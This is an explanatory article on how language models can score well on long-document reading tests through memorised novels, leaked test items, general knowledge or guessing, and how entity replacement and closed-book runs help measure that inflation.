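# Benchmark leakage and entity replacement in tests of language models on long documents

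## How a model can answer questions about a document without reading it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To test how well a model handles long texts, researchers give it a document, such as a novel, a company filing or a scientific paper, and ask questions about the contents. Leakage is any route by which the model can answer a question from its training instead of from the document, and it makes the test overstate how well the model reads. One defence is entity replacement, in which testers change the names in the document, the questions and the answers so that knowledge of the original is less useful.

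### Training, prompts and scores

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), largely by crawling the internet, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the correct next token more probable. The model doesn't store copies of the texts, but it can reproduce a passage or fact that appears often enough in them. Memory here means knowledge stored in the parameters in this way. Outsiders rarely know what text a model was trained on. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, point out that crawling on this scale makes it very hard to tell whether a given test was in the training data, and that the makers of the best models keep their data secret.

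The prompt is the text that a user gives the finished model. In a reading test, it is the document followed by a question. Every model has a limit on the length of its prompt, and a novel can exceed it. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with limits between 32,000 and a million tokens on English novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens, and recorded a failure when a book did not fit. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) cut off the end of the novel instead, and *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed the middle and joined the two ends. If the missing pages contained the answer to a question, the model cannot find it by reading, but a correct answer still counts toward its score.

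NovelQA is a good example of how people build these tests. Its annotators, mostly students of English literature, wrote questions about novels they already knew, half of them by filling in templates and half freely. For each question they gave a short answer and the evidence for it in the book. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, drafted three wrong options per question for a multiple-choice version, and the researchers checked them. The test has 2,305 questions on 89 novels. One question, about the heroine of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, is "What does Clarissa repair in preparation for the night's party?" The answer is her green dress.

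*SQuAD* (2016), a test on short Wikipedia passages, defines the two traditional measures for scoring that answer. Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the model's, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference answer is "her green dress" and the model writes "a green dress". Exact match gives zero because "her" is missing. With the article ignored, P = 1 and R = 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. But the wrong answer "her green hat" gets an F1 of 0.67, while the correct answer "the torn frock" gets zero.

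Because of oddities like these, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) call F1 unreliable in *LongBench v2* and use only multiple-choice questions with four options. Wang and colleagues also kept open questions and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human judges. Bai and colleagues object that model judges are costly and can be biased, but a model that picks at random on their questions gets 25%.

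### Six routes to "her dress"

The test is meant to measure how well a model answers by reading. The model is given the novel in its prompt, finds the scene in which Clarissa mends the dress in her drawing-room, connects it with the party that evening, and answers.

The model may instead have retained the scene from pretraining, since Woolf's novel has been online for years. A book's fame alone is a poor guide to how much of it a particular model can recite. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote out over 97% of the words of *The Great Gatsby* but only 2% of *Beloved*. But a model can answer questions about a book without being able to recite it.

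A model may also remember a study guide or summary of the book, which is especially useful when the test questions were written from one. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues had annotators write questions about books and film scripts using only Wikipedia plot summaries. Annotators then judged all but 2.3% of the questions answerable from the summary. The summaries run to about 650 tokens and the stories to about 60,000, so a model that had absorbed the Wikipedia page would have nearly all the information needed to answer the questions, in about a hundredth of the length. Summaries do leave things out, and might or might not mention a detail such as a dress mended before a party. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss minor details partly because films, reviews and fan writing drop them, and these retellings may be more common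 in training data than the book itself.

A fourth possibility is that the model remembers the question about Clarissa and its answer from the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case from November 2026. After answering one test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, though none of them was in its prompt. The researchers recovered 85% of OpenBookQA, a general-knowledge quiz, in this way. OpenBookQA has short questions and no long document, but the mechanism does not depend on length.

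Even a model that has never seen Woolf's writing or the test can sometimes answer from general knowledge. If a woman is getting ready for a party and has something to repair, a dress is a sensible guess. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, compared accuracy when models got the question and the document (the with-document score) with accuracy when they got the question alone (the closed-book score). Averaged over 12 models, the with-document score was 0.73 and the closed-book score was 0.31. Without the document, models could still answer questions that relied on common sense or general policy moderately well, but they struggled with questions about the document's particulars. When asked for the starting point of one strategic initiative, for example, a model answered with the well-known 2030 Agenda, but the document gave 2016. General knowledge may not explain all of the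 0.31, since the models may have already seen some of the documents.

Finally, a model can guess. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time on average, and badly made options make guessing easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to choose between answer options without seeing the questions, and it was right 83% of the time on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model can also infer the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) showed only the options to models that write out their reasoning, and they sometimes did this. On ARC, a science test, the reconstructed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model then chose correctly, and in 9% of those where it chose wrongly. Similarly,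 if the options in the Clarissa question were a dress, a marriage, a bridge and a reputation, a model could infer that the question was about "repair".

A benchmark score doesn't distinguish between the six. They can also work together. Partial memory of a scene can help a model find it faster, and memory of how a book ends can help it read an ambiguous sentence correctly. *NanoKnow* (2026) offers some evidence of such mixing from small models whose pretraining data are public. Even with a relevant passage in the prompt, these models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in pretraining. This suggests that models still draw on memory when given a document, although those questions may simply have been easier.

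### Source exposure and item contamination

Remembering the novel and remembering the study guide both depend on source exposure, which means that the training data included the document or summaries or discussions of it. Remembering the test item depends on item contamination, which means that the training data included the test's own questions or answers, word for word or reworded. General knowledge also comes from training, so it counts as leakage in the broad sense, but it doesn't depend on source exposure or item contamination.

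The Clarissa question shows that source exposure and item contamination can occur separately. Suppose a developer finished collecting training data in 2023, before NovelQA existed. The data could include a hundred copies of *Mrs Dalloway* but not the question, which would be source exposure without item contamination. Now suppose another developer filters out every copy of the novel and every page about it, but overlooks a file in a code repository that pairs the question with "her dress". The second developer's model can still answer correctly, through item contamination alone.

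The first situation arises in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3 8b, a model from Meta, could name the speaker of each line of dialogue in 28 novels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The correct speaker labels for six of the novels came out in June 2023, after the model's knowledge cutoff of March 2023 (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing). The model could therefore have known those six novels but not their labels.

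Wang and colleagues keep NovelQA's reference answers private, which is sensible because test items can leak into training data. Sainz and colleagues describe crawlers that collect whole test sets from the code-sharing site GitHub, and companies that retrain commercial models on what users, including researchers running tests, type in. But keeping the answers private doesn't stop a model from learning the answer to the Clarissa question from the novel itself, since every copy of *Mrs Dalloway* contains it.

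Sainz and colleagues instead distinguish "raw text contamination", where the model has seen the text underlying a test, from "annotation contamination", where it has seen the labels that people added. They regard an experiment as void once the test labels are in the training data, and treat exposure to the raw text as less serious. That ordering makes sense for many language tasks, such as marking the grammar of a sentence, where the text doesn't supply the labels. In a reading test the text contains the answers, so exposure to it is much more serious. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a broader definition, which counts any leaked information that gives a signal for a correct answer and so would include the study guide too.

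### Why long documents are so exposed

Testers can write new paragraphs for a short test, but a novel takes a year or more to write, so hardly anyone writes a long document just to test a model. Writing the questions is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $3,500 on annotation, a little more than a dollar per question. Bai and colleagues paid 100 yuan for each question that passed review, with bonuses for long documents and hard questions, and a further 25 yuan to the reviewer. Kočiský and colleagues used summaries because they judged it impractical to have people write questions from entire books. Testers therefore use documents that already exist. NovelQA draws mainly on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books out of copyright. Bai and colleagues had annotators upload documents they had read or used themselves, such as research papers, textbooks and novels, and their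 test also includes financial and government reports. A web crawler would probably find much of this material.

Long documents worth asking about are also discussed in other texts. A well-known novel has an encyclopedia page, reviews, film versions and reading-group questions, and a large company's annual report has press coverage and analysts' notes. Testers often choose documents that have such coverage. Du and colleagues admitted a novel only if it had an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, because they generated their questions from those pages. They then used counts of Google results to discard questions that seemed too obscure to interest real readers. Both steps make the test more natural, but they also favour material that is likely to be in a model's training data. Of 11,584 generated questions, only 1,124 passed all the checks. Most of the rest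 were removed by a later filter, which rejected every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book.

Models have not been exposed to every novel. Zhang and colleagues kept the original names in some of the novels they used because those books were too new or too little known for the models to identify.

### What changing the names does

Entity replacement substitutes new names for the people, places, organisations, products and works in a document, and makes the same substitutions in the questions and answers. Each name and its variants are replaced consistently throughout, so the plot stays coherent and a reader can still answer every question. This removes the link between the text in the prompt and whatever the model learned about the original under its old names.

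Applied to the first sentence of *Mrs Dalloway*, it looks like this:

> Before: Mrs. Dalloway said she would buy the flowers herself.
>
> After: Mrs. Pemberton said she would buy the flowers herself.

Replacing the name Clarissa with Harriet changes the question to "What does Harriet repair in preparation for the night's party?" The novel's title must also be removed, because NovelQA's prompts include it.

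Entity replacement is older than today's models. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) replaced the names in news stories with neutral labels, so that the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212" and the BBC "ent381". Zhang and colleagues replaced the main characters' names in whole novels with unrelated ones and called the results "fake novels". *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to short factual questions. It renames a real band "Mellow Vibes Harmony", for example, and leaves the facts about it unchanged.

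Replacement is meant to stop a model from answering from memory of the novel, the study guide or the test item. It works best when the answer is a name. Clarissa's old suitor Peter Walsh visits her while she is sewing. If the altered book calls him Martin Hale and a question asks who the visitor is, a model that answers "Peter Walsh" from memory is wrong. Replacement protects the question about the dress less well, because "her dress" is correct under either set of names. A model that recognises the book despite the changes can still use what it remembers, and the sentence about the flowers is one of the best-known openings in English fiction.

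Replacing names doesn't stop a model from using general knowledge or guessing. Mending a dress before a party is as likely for Harriet Pemberton as for Clarissa Dalloway, and if the answer options give away the right choice, they still do so after the names have changed. By Hermann and colleagues' own counts, a program could answer 30.5% of their questions on CNN stories correctly by picking the placeholder that occurred most often in the article. They believed that their placeholders left a model no strategy except to use the document, but counting placeholders uses the document without requiring any understanding of it.

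## How exposure in training raises test scores

Evidence that a model was trained on a text does not show that the training raised its test score. A model trained on a novel may have memorized almost none of it. It may also have memorized much of the novel and still score no higher on a reading test, because it would have found the answers in the document anyway. For whole books, researchers have mainly measured how much models memorize, while the experiments that measure an effect on scores use short questions.

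### How much of a book a model retains

The most detailed measurements come from research on copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others used for training. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

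The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, which is tiny unless each token's probability is close to 1. Even at 90% per token, p is about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

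A model might also produce a predictable sentence that it had never seen. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books that came out in 2025, after the Llama models they tested had been trained. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of the books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every other passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, so a threshold of one in a thousand is very cautious.

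Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, even in Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that had memorised the most. But the same model had 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers got it to write out nearly the whole book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". It had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, so the average does not show that the model had memorised some books almost entirely.

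The differences between models are just as large. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% in two Chinese models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their developers haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so this gap could reflect different training data. *Harry Potter* allows a cleaner comparison, between three models that were all trained on Books3. With a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage was 90.9% in Llama 3.1 70B, 25.5% in the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in the much smaller Pythia 12B. So knowing that a book was in the training data isn't enough to tell how much of it a model remembers.

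A book's popularity roughly predicts how well a model can reconstruct its text. *Memorization* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Llama 3.1 reconstructed passages from 32 books. The similarity between its output and the real text had a correlation of 0.5 with the book's number of reader ratings, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Popularity made no apparent difference among books added to the collection after the model's knowledge cutoff, as one would expect if popular books are easier to reconstruct because the web has more copies of them.

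These figures probably understate how much models have memorized, partly because the prompts were short. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* before each continuation, coverage rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A reading test supplies far more of the book and might trigger even more recall. This matters most when the novel exceeds the model's input limit and the tester has cut the pages containing the answer. The method also counts only identical wording. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, a later paper by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, found significantly more extraction when small differences were allowed. Neither method would detect that a model can say who visits Clarissa Dalloway if it can't reproduce the scene.

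A match does not prove that a model was trained on the book, because the model may have memorised the passage from another source. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still continue a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama.

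Commercial models show the same unevenness. *Extracting books from production language models* recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% is a poor measure of how much of the book it memorized.

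*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* later reported that, after further training, commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts any run of five words that matches the book anywhere, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, whereas researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, and these summaries often repeated the book's phrases. Cooper, who co-wrote the extraction studies above, accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. The objection to the 85–90% figure seems right, because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes no test on books that the models could not have seen, which would be needed to tell how much of the figure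 came from memory.

All these results concern whole books, so they bear directly on tests like NovelQA. But the researchers asked the models to continue the books rather than answer questions about them. The results show that the models were trained on the books and memorized text from them. They don't show how much either raises test scores.

### When models write out the test itself

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides the clearest recent evidence of item contamination. It examined four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any accompanying options or passage, and the correct answer. The item could not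 be in the prompt, and the model's version could differ from the original only in capitalization and spacing.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced most of OpenBookQA, also reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. In one problem it copied a typo, "examble". It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, but the figures for the models from DeepSeek and Tencent were below 10%.

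The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked item wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2 | 3 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4 | 2 |

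The Anti-Hack score in the third column gives no credit for a leaked question, even if the model could have solved it unaided, so it doesn't show what the models would have scored with clean training data. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Since 85.4% of the questions leaked, only 14.6% could earn credit, and ERNIE answered about 97% of those correctly, almost the same rate as on the leaked ones. On GSM8K the same calculation gives about 86% for the remaining questions and 92% for the leaked ones.

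Such small gaps have at least two possible explanations. ERNIE may be able to solve most of these questions without having seen them, or it may remember the remaining ones too, even though it didn't write them out. The data don't show which is correct, but they do show that ERNIE's first place depends on questions that were almost certainly in its training data, which is reason enough to distrust that ranking.

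A model can reproduce a test item without having been trained on it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence of a pair can produce the other, so the researchers don't treat these matches as leakage. Finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data were clean either, since a model may have memorized an item but not reproduce it when tested.

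Almost all of the 20 tests consist of short questions. DROP, which asks about a single passage, is the closest to a reading test, and the models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of its items, including the passage. The same matching rule would be useless for a test on novels, because a model would have to write out the entire book to meet it. Testers would need to look for only the question and answer.

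### Measuring what exposure does to a score

The obvious way to estimate the effect is to compare a model's accuracy on questions it has and hasn't seen. *NanoKnow* reports such a comparison for small models with public training data. One model, with 1.9 billion parameters, answered questions people had typed into Google. Without any passage to read, it got 19.6% right when the answer appeared in a relevant context in its training data and 0.8% right when the researchers found no such context. Among questions with answers in the data, accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer was found in more than 50 documents as when it was found in five or fewer.

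Exposure probably explains much of this, but the two groups also differ in other ways. One question without support in the training data asks who won "last year's" college basketball title, which nobody can answer without knowing the year. Answers that appear in many documents may also be easier to guess. To rule out such differences, researchers have to control which items a model sees and compare it with a similar model that has not seen them.

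*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 small programming tasks. In a typical one, a program must select the records whose value is at least some threshold, and the model chooses the threshold from 3, 5, 7 and 9, all of which are sensible. A private list pairs each task's code with the option that counts as correct, so a model that has never seen the list can only guess.

Singh trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour and leave the original parameters as they were. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half the tasks and the other learned the answers to the other half. Every task thus had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. The effect of exposure is the average difference between them over all N tasks:

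effect = (1/N) × Σ (accuracy with exposure − accuracy without exposure)

This compares each task with itself, so the difference in scores can't come from the exposed tasks being easier. It also can't come from the extra training as such, because both sides of the comparison use an adapter with the same amount of training.

Singh ran the experiment with two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and two programming languages, SQL and Python. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25% in all four combinations, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 points (Mistral on SQL) to 10.7 points (Gemma on SQL), and all four gains were statistically significant. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gains were about the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points.

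In another version, Singh renamed the tables, columns and data fields that the programs use, which is close to what entity replacement does to a novel. The effect of exposure was smaller for Gemma on SQL and Mistral on Python, but it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points across the four combinations of model and language. The task's code and correct answer stayed the same, so a model could still use what it had learned. Similar cues could remain in a novel's plot after its names are replaced.

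The sizes of these effects shouldn't be carried over to other tests. Each adapter was trained on each of its answers 64 times, in two formats, which is heavy exposure. But Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence during testing, and a different setting would presumably have given a different effect. Each adapter was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The exposure was also concentrated and came after pretraining, whereas leaked test items are usually scattered through a vast amount of other training text.

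Memory also has less room to raise scores in a reading test than in Singh's tasks. Those tasks are impossible without the private list, so every remembered answer replaces a guess. A model with the novel in its prompt can find many answers by reading, so memory helps only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If it would get 90% right by reading alone, leakage can add at most 10 points. The gain could be much larger for a model that reads poorly or receives a novel with half the pages missing.

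Other experiments use real tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports one in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two sets of examples. The first had 15,000 clean examples, and the second had 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each item from six tests, mostly in mathematics. The average score on those tests was 42.5% after training on the first set and 53.3% after training on the second. Training on 1.2 million clean examples, about 90 times as much data as the set with leaked items, gave a higher average of 61.2%. The gain from leaked items varied widely. It was more than 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

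The test items appeared late in these models' training. Studying exposure during pretraining requires training models from scratch, which is expensive, so researchers use small ones. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test with 5,000 problems. Singh cites the results as showing that the effect on scores depends on the number of copies.

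The advantage from exposure can fade with further training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted test questions early in a pretraining run and measured accuracy after a long stretch of training on other text. Questions that the model had seen 144 times still had a significant advantage, but those repeated an intermediate number of times did not. The questions with the fewest repetitions also had an advantage, which the researchers suspect was because that group happened to be easier. Such differences in difficulty can distort comparisons between different groups of questions. Because the effect of exposure can fade, finding a test item in the training data doesn't prove that the item still affects the score.

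These experiments show that exposure can raise scores and that the size of the effect depends on the model, the test, the number of repetitions and the timing. None of them used a long document, so the effect on scores for a novel or a company filing still has to be measured for each test.

### Why removing exact copies is not enough

Developers commonly try to keep test items out of their training data by searching for long runs of words that also occur in a test and deleting the text around them. This catches copies but misses rewordings. Suppose someone who has never heard of NovelQA posts the question "Which garment does Mrs Dalloway mend before her guests arrive?" on a reading group's web page, with the answer underneath. The question shares only the word "does" with NovelQA's question about what Clarissa repairs, so the filter would leave both the question and the answer in the training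 data.

Researchers have measured how common such rewordings are in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They converted training examples and test questions into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings) and had a language model judge whether the closest pairs were equivalent. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, plus all the data from the later stages of training. Even so, they found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. Programmers often write such functions, so many of these duplicates probably arose independently.

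To find out whether rewording matters, the same researchers gave Olmo 3 further training on half of the items in MuSR, a reasoning test that includes short murder mysteries. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 88% after training on exact copies, and to between 86% and 88% after training on rewritten versions. Surprisingly, accuracy rose just as much on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form.

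That experiment used only test material, which is unrealistic. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR items, four for each of 125 originals. They chose this rate to match what they had found for MBPP. Accuracy on the 125 items was higher than in a clean run by 16.9 points for Olmo 3, 13.2 for Qwen3-8B and 15.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the 125 items held out of training, it was higher by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points. Olmo 3's score on another test of detective stories stayed about the same, so the model seems to have improved at MuSR without getting much better at solving mysteries in general.

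Leakage is harder to measure if training on some items also raises scores on the others, because comparing seen and unseen items within one model will then miss part of the effect. Similar spillover might help explain why ERNIE did so well on questions that it never wrote out.

Rewording doesn't always preserve the benefit. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of test items raised Olmo 3's accuracy on those items from 37% to 48%, but rewritten copies barely helped, and the most heavily altered versions lowered it to 28%. Results on MBPP fell in between. MuSR is the closest of these tests to reading, since the model has to draw conclusions from a story, but its stories are very short compared with a novel.

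*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to fragments of solutions, online discussions, and text that one model has written to train another, all of which a filter for exact copies can miss. The paper's experiment is weak support because it infers contamination indirectly from 100 multiple-choice questions, but the list is plausible. Filters also miss some exact copies. In the data for one of the later stages of Olmo 3's training, the researchers who searched for rewordings found word-for-word copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a test on which the developer reports the model's score.

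For tests on long documents such as novels, removing every wording of every question from the training data would not be enough, because the documents themselves contain the answers. Developers could also delete *Mrs Dalloway* and everything written about it, but few would want a model with almost no information about Woolf. Testers don't control the training data, but they can ask the questions without the document and count how many the model still answers correctly.

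## Measuring leakage before changing a test

The simplest check is a closed-book run, in which the tester gives the model the whole test with the usual questions, settings and scoring, but without the document. The tester has to prompt the model to answer anyway, because some models will otherwise reply that they can't answer without the text and will score low however much they remember. Wang and colleagues told models to try their best from their own knowledge.

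It is also better to ask each question in a separate prompt, because one question can contain information that helps a model answer another. To save money, Wang and colleagues sent all the questions about a novel together, about 26 on average. One of their questions on *Les Misérables* mentions the bishop's last dinner with Jean Valjean, which would help a model that could not otherwise recall how the two men are connected.

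The tester then repeats the run with the title and author added, still without the text. "What does Clarissa repair in preparation for the night's party?" doesn't identify the book, and a model that can recall Woolf's scene might still answer about Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa*. The difference between the runs shows how many answers depend on identifying the book. If the with-document prompt names the book, the run with the title is the fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both name the novel in their closed-book prompts, so their results correspond to the run with the title.

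*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test built from exam questions, uses a similar cue. The researchers gave three models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest, with and without the name and year of the exam. Adding the name and year brought no clear improvement, which they took as a sign that the scores did not come mainly from memorised questions. This evidence is weak because the models usually didn't try to reproduce the question.

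Both runs measure the combined effect of source exposure, item contamination, general knowledge and lucky guesses. Reading the correct answers helps separate these causes. In *MGAL*, a model without the document gave the correct target date for malaria goals, which is public knowledge, but not the number of obstacles a document listed. If a model gets several details like the number of obstacles right, it was probably trained on the document or the test.

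### From two scores to an estimate of inflation

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* defines two measures:

leakage error = closed-book accuracy

answerability = with-document accuracy − closed-book accuracy

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the document and 75 with it. The leakage error is 40% and the answerability is 35 points. Memory may inflate the score by less than 40 points, because the model could have found many of those 40 answers by reading the document.

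To estimate how many, assume that all 40 answers stay right when the model gets the document. The other 35 correct answers must then come from the 60 questions that it couldn't answer from memory, so it reads successfully 35/60 = 58% of the time. Assume also that it would do equally well on the 40 questions it already knew. Without any memory it would score 58%, and the inflation is about 17 points. With C for the closed-book score, D for the with-document score and r for the success rate of reading:

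r = (D − C) / (1 − C)

inflation = D − r = C × (1 − r)

The factor 1 − r makes the inflation smaller than the leakage error, since memory adds nothing where reading would have succeeded.

The tester compares the two runs question by question to check whether the known answers stay right. If only 36 of the 40 stay right, then 39 of the other 60 are right, r is 65%, and the inflation is 10 points. With the document, a model can answer one of the 40 wrongly because the long text distracts it or because its closed-book answer was a lucky guess.

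An experiment in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) suggests that models can keep giving remembered answers even when a document contradicts them. Two models were asked trivia questions from TriviaQA after the answer in the document was replaced with a different one. They gave the original answer about as often as they had answered correctly with no document. But the paper studies a design that compresses what a model reads, so other models may rely more on the document.

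It is harder to check whether the model would read equally well for the questions it can answer from memory, because nobody can remove the 40 answers from its memory and rerun the test. In many tests it probably wouldn't, because facts that a novel repeats, such as who marries whom, are easier both to remember and to find. If the model would have found 36 of the 40 answers by reading, its score without memory would be 71% and the inflation only 4 points. If it would have found 12, the inflation would be 28 points. The inflation would reach 40 points only if the model would have found none of them.

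A second model that knows little about the books can help show whether the two groups of questions are equally hard to answer by reading. If it does about equally well with the document on the 40 known questions and the other 60, they probably are. If it gets 80% of the 40 and 60% of the 60, the known questions are easier, and 17 points is too high. It also makes sense to do the calculation separately for each type of question, because some types are harder. With the novel in its prompt, GPT-4 answered 64% of NovelQA's ordinary single-passage questions but only 38% of those about minor details.

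On a test of 100 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from chance alone. The real margin is often wider because a model that knows a novel well tends to know the answers to several questions about it. Twenty questions on each of five novels therefore give weaker evidence than two questions on each of fifty novels.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

If the questions have four options, some of the 40 closed-book answers are luck. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives:

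k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A closed-book score of 40% then means the model can answer 20% of the questions without guessing. It gets those right, plus a quarter of the other 80% by chance. The same correction lowers the with-document score from 75% to 67%.

The estimate for reading doesn't change, since (67 − 20)/80 is still 58%. But a model without memory would guess on the 42 questions where its reading failed and get a quarter of them right. It would score about 69%, so memory accounts for only about 6 points of the 75%, compared with 17 for open questions.

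The correction assumes that a model with no knowledge picks each option equally often. If the wrong options are implausible, such a model will score above 25%, and the formula will count some of its good guesses as knowledge. Shuffling the options and repeating the run helps identify lucky answers, because a model that guesses evenly has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting the same question right in all three of three runs. Shuffling doesn't help with implausible options, which are as easy to rule out in any order.

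### Closed-book scores on novels

Wang and colleagues ran four models on NovelQA with and without the novels. The last column gives r, calculated for the open questions.

| Model | Four options, closed-book | Four options, with novel | Open, closed-book | Open, with novel | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 71.8% | 34.3% | 46.9% | 19% |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8% | 66.8% | 22.4% | 46.0% | 31% |
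| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 33.6% | 43.5% | 14.1% | 30.9% | 20% |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 33.1% | 49.2% | 15.5% | 32.4% | 20% |

(For three of the models, the drops that Wang and colleagues print beside their closed-book scores don't match their main results. For GPT-4 with four options they print 9.06 points, but the difference is 10.86.)

GPT-4 could answer a third of the open questions without the novel. With the novel it scored about the same as Claude 2.1, but the estimate puts it well behind Claude and level with two much smaller models. The estimate probably understates how well GPT-4 reads. Its prompt could hold 128,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 for the others, so it missed more of the long novels. With the text in its prompt, it may also have missed some questions it could answer from memory. Still, its tie with Claude clearly doesn't show that the two read equally well.

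GPT-4's closed-book score on the multiple-choice questions is still 48% after correcting for guessing, far above its 34% on open questions. The options must therefore have helped in some way other than allowing lucky guesses. GPT-4 might recognise an answer that it can't produce, or rule out options that don't fit what it remembers of the plot.

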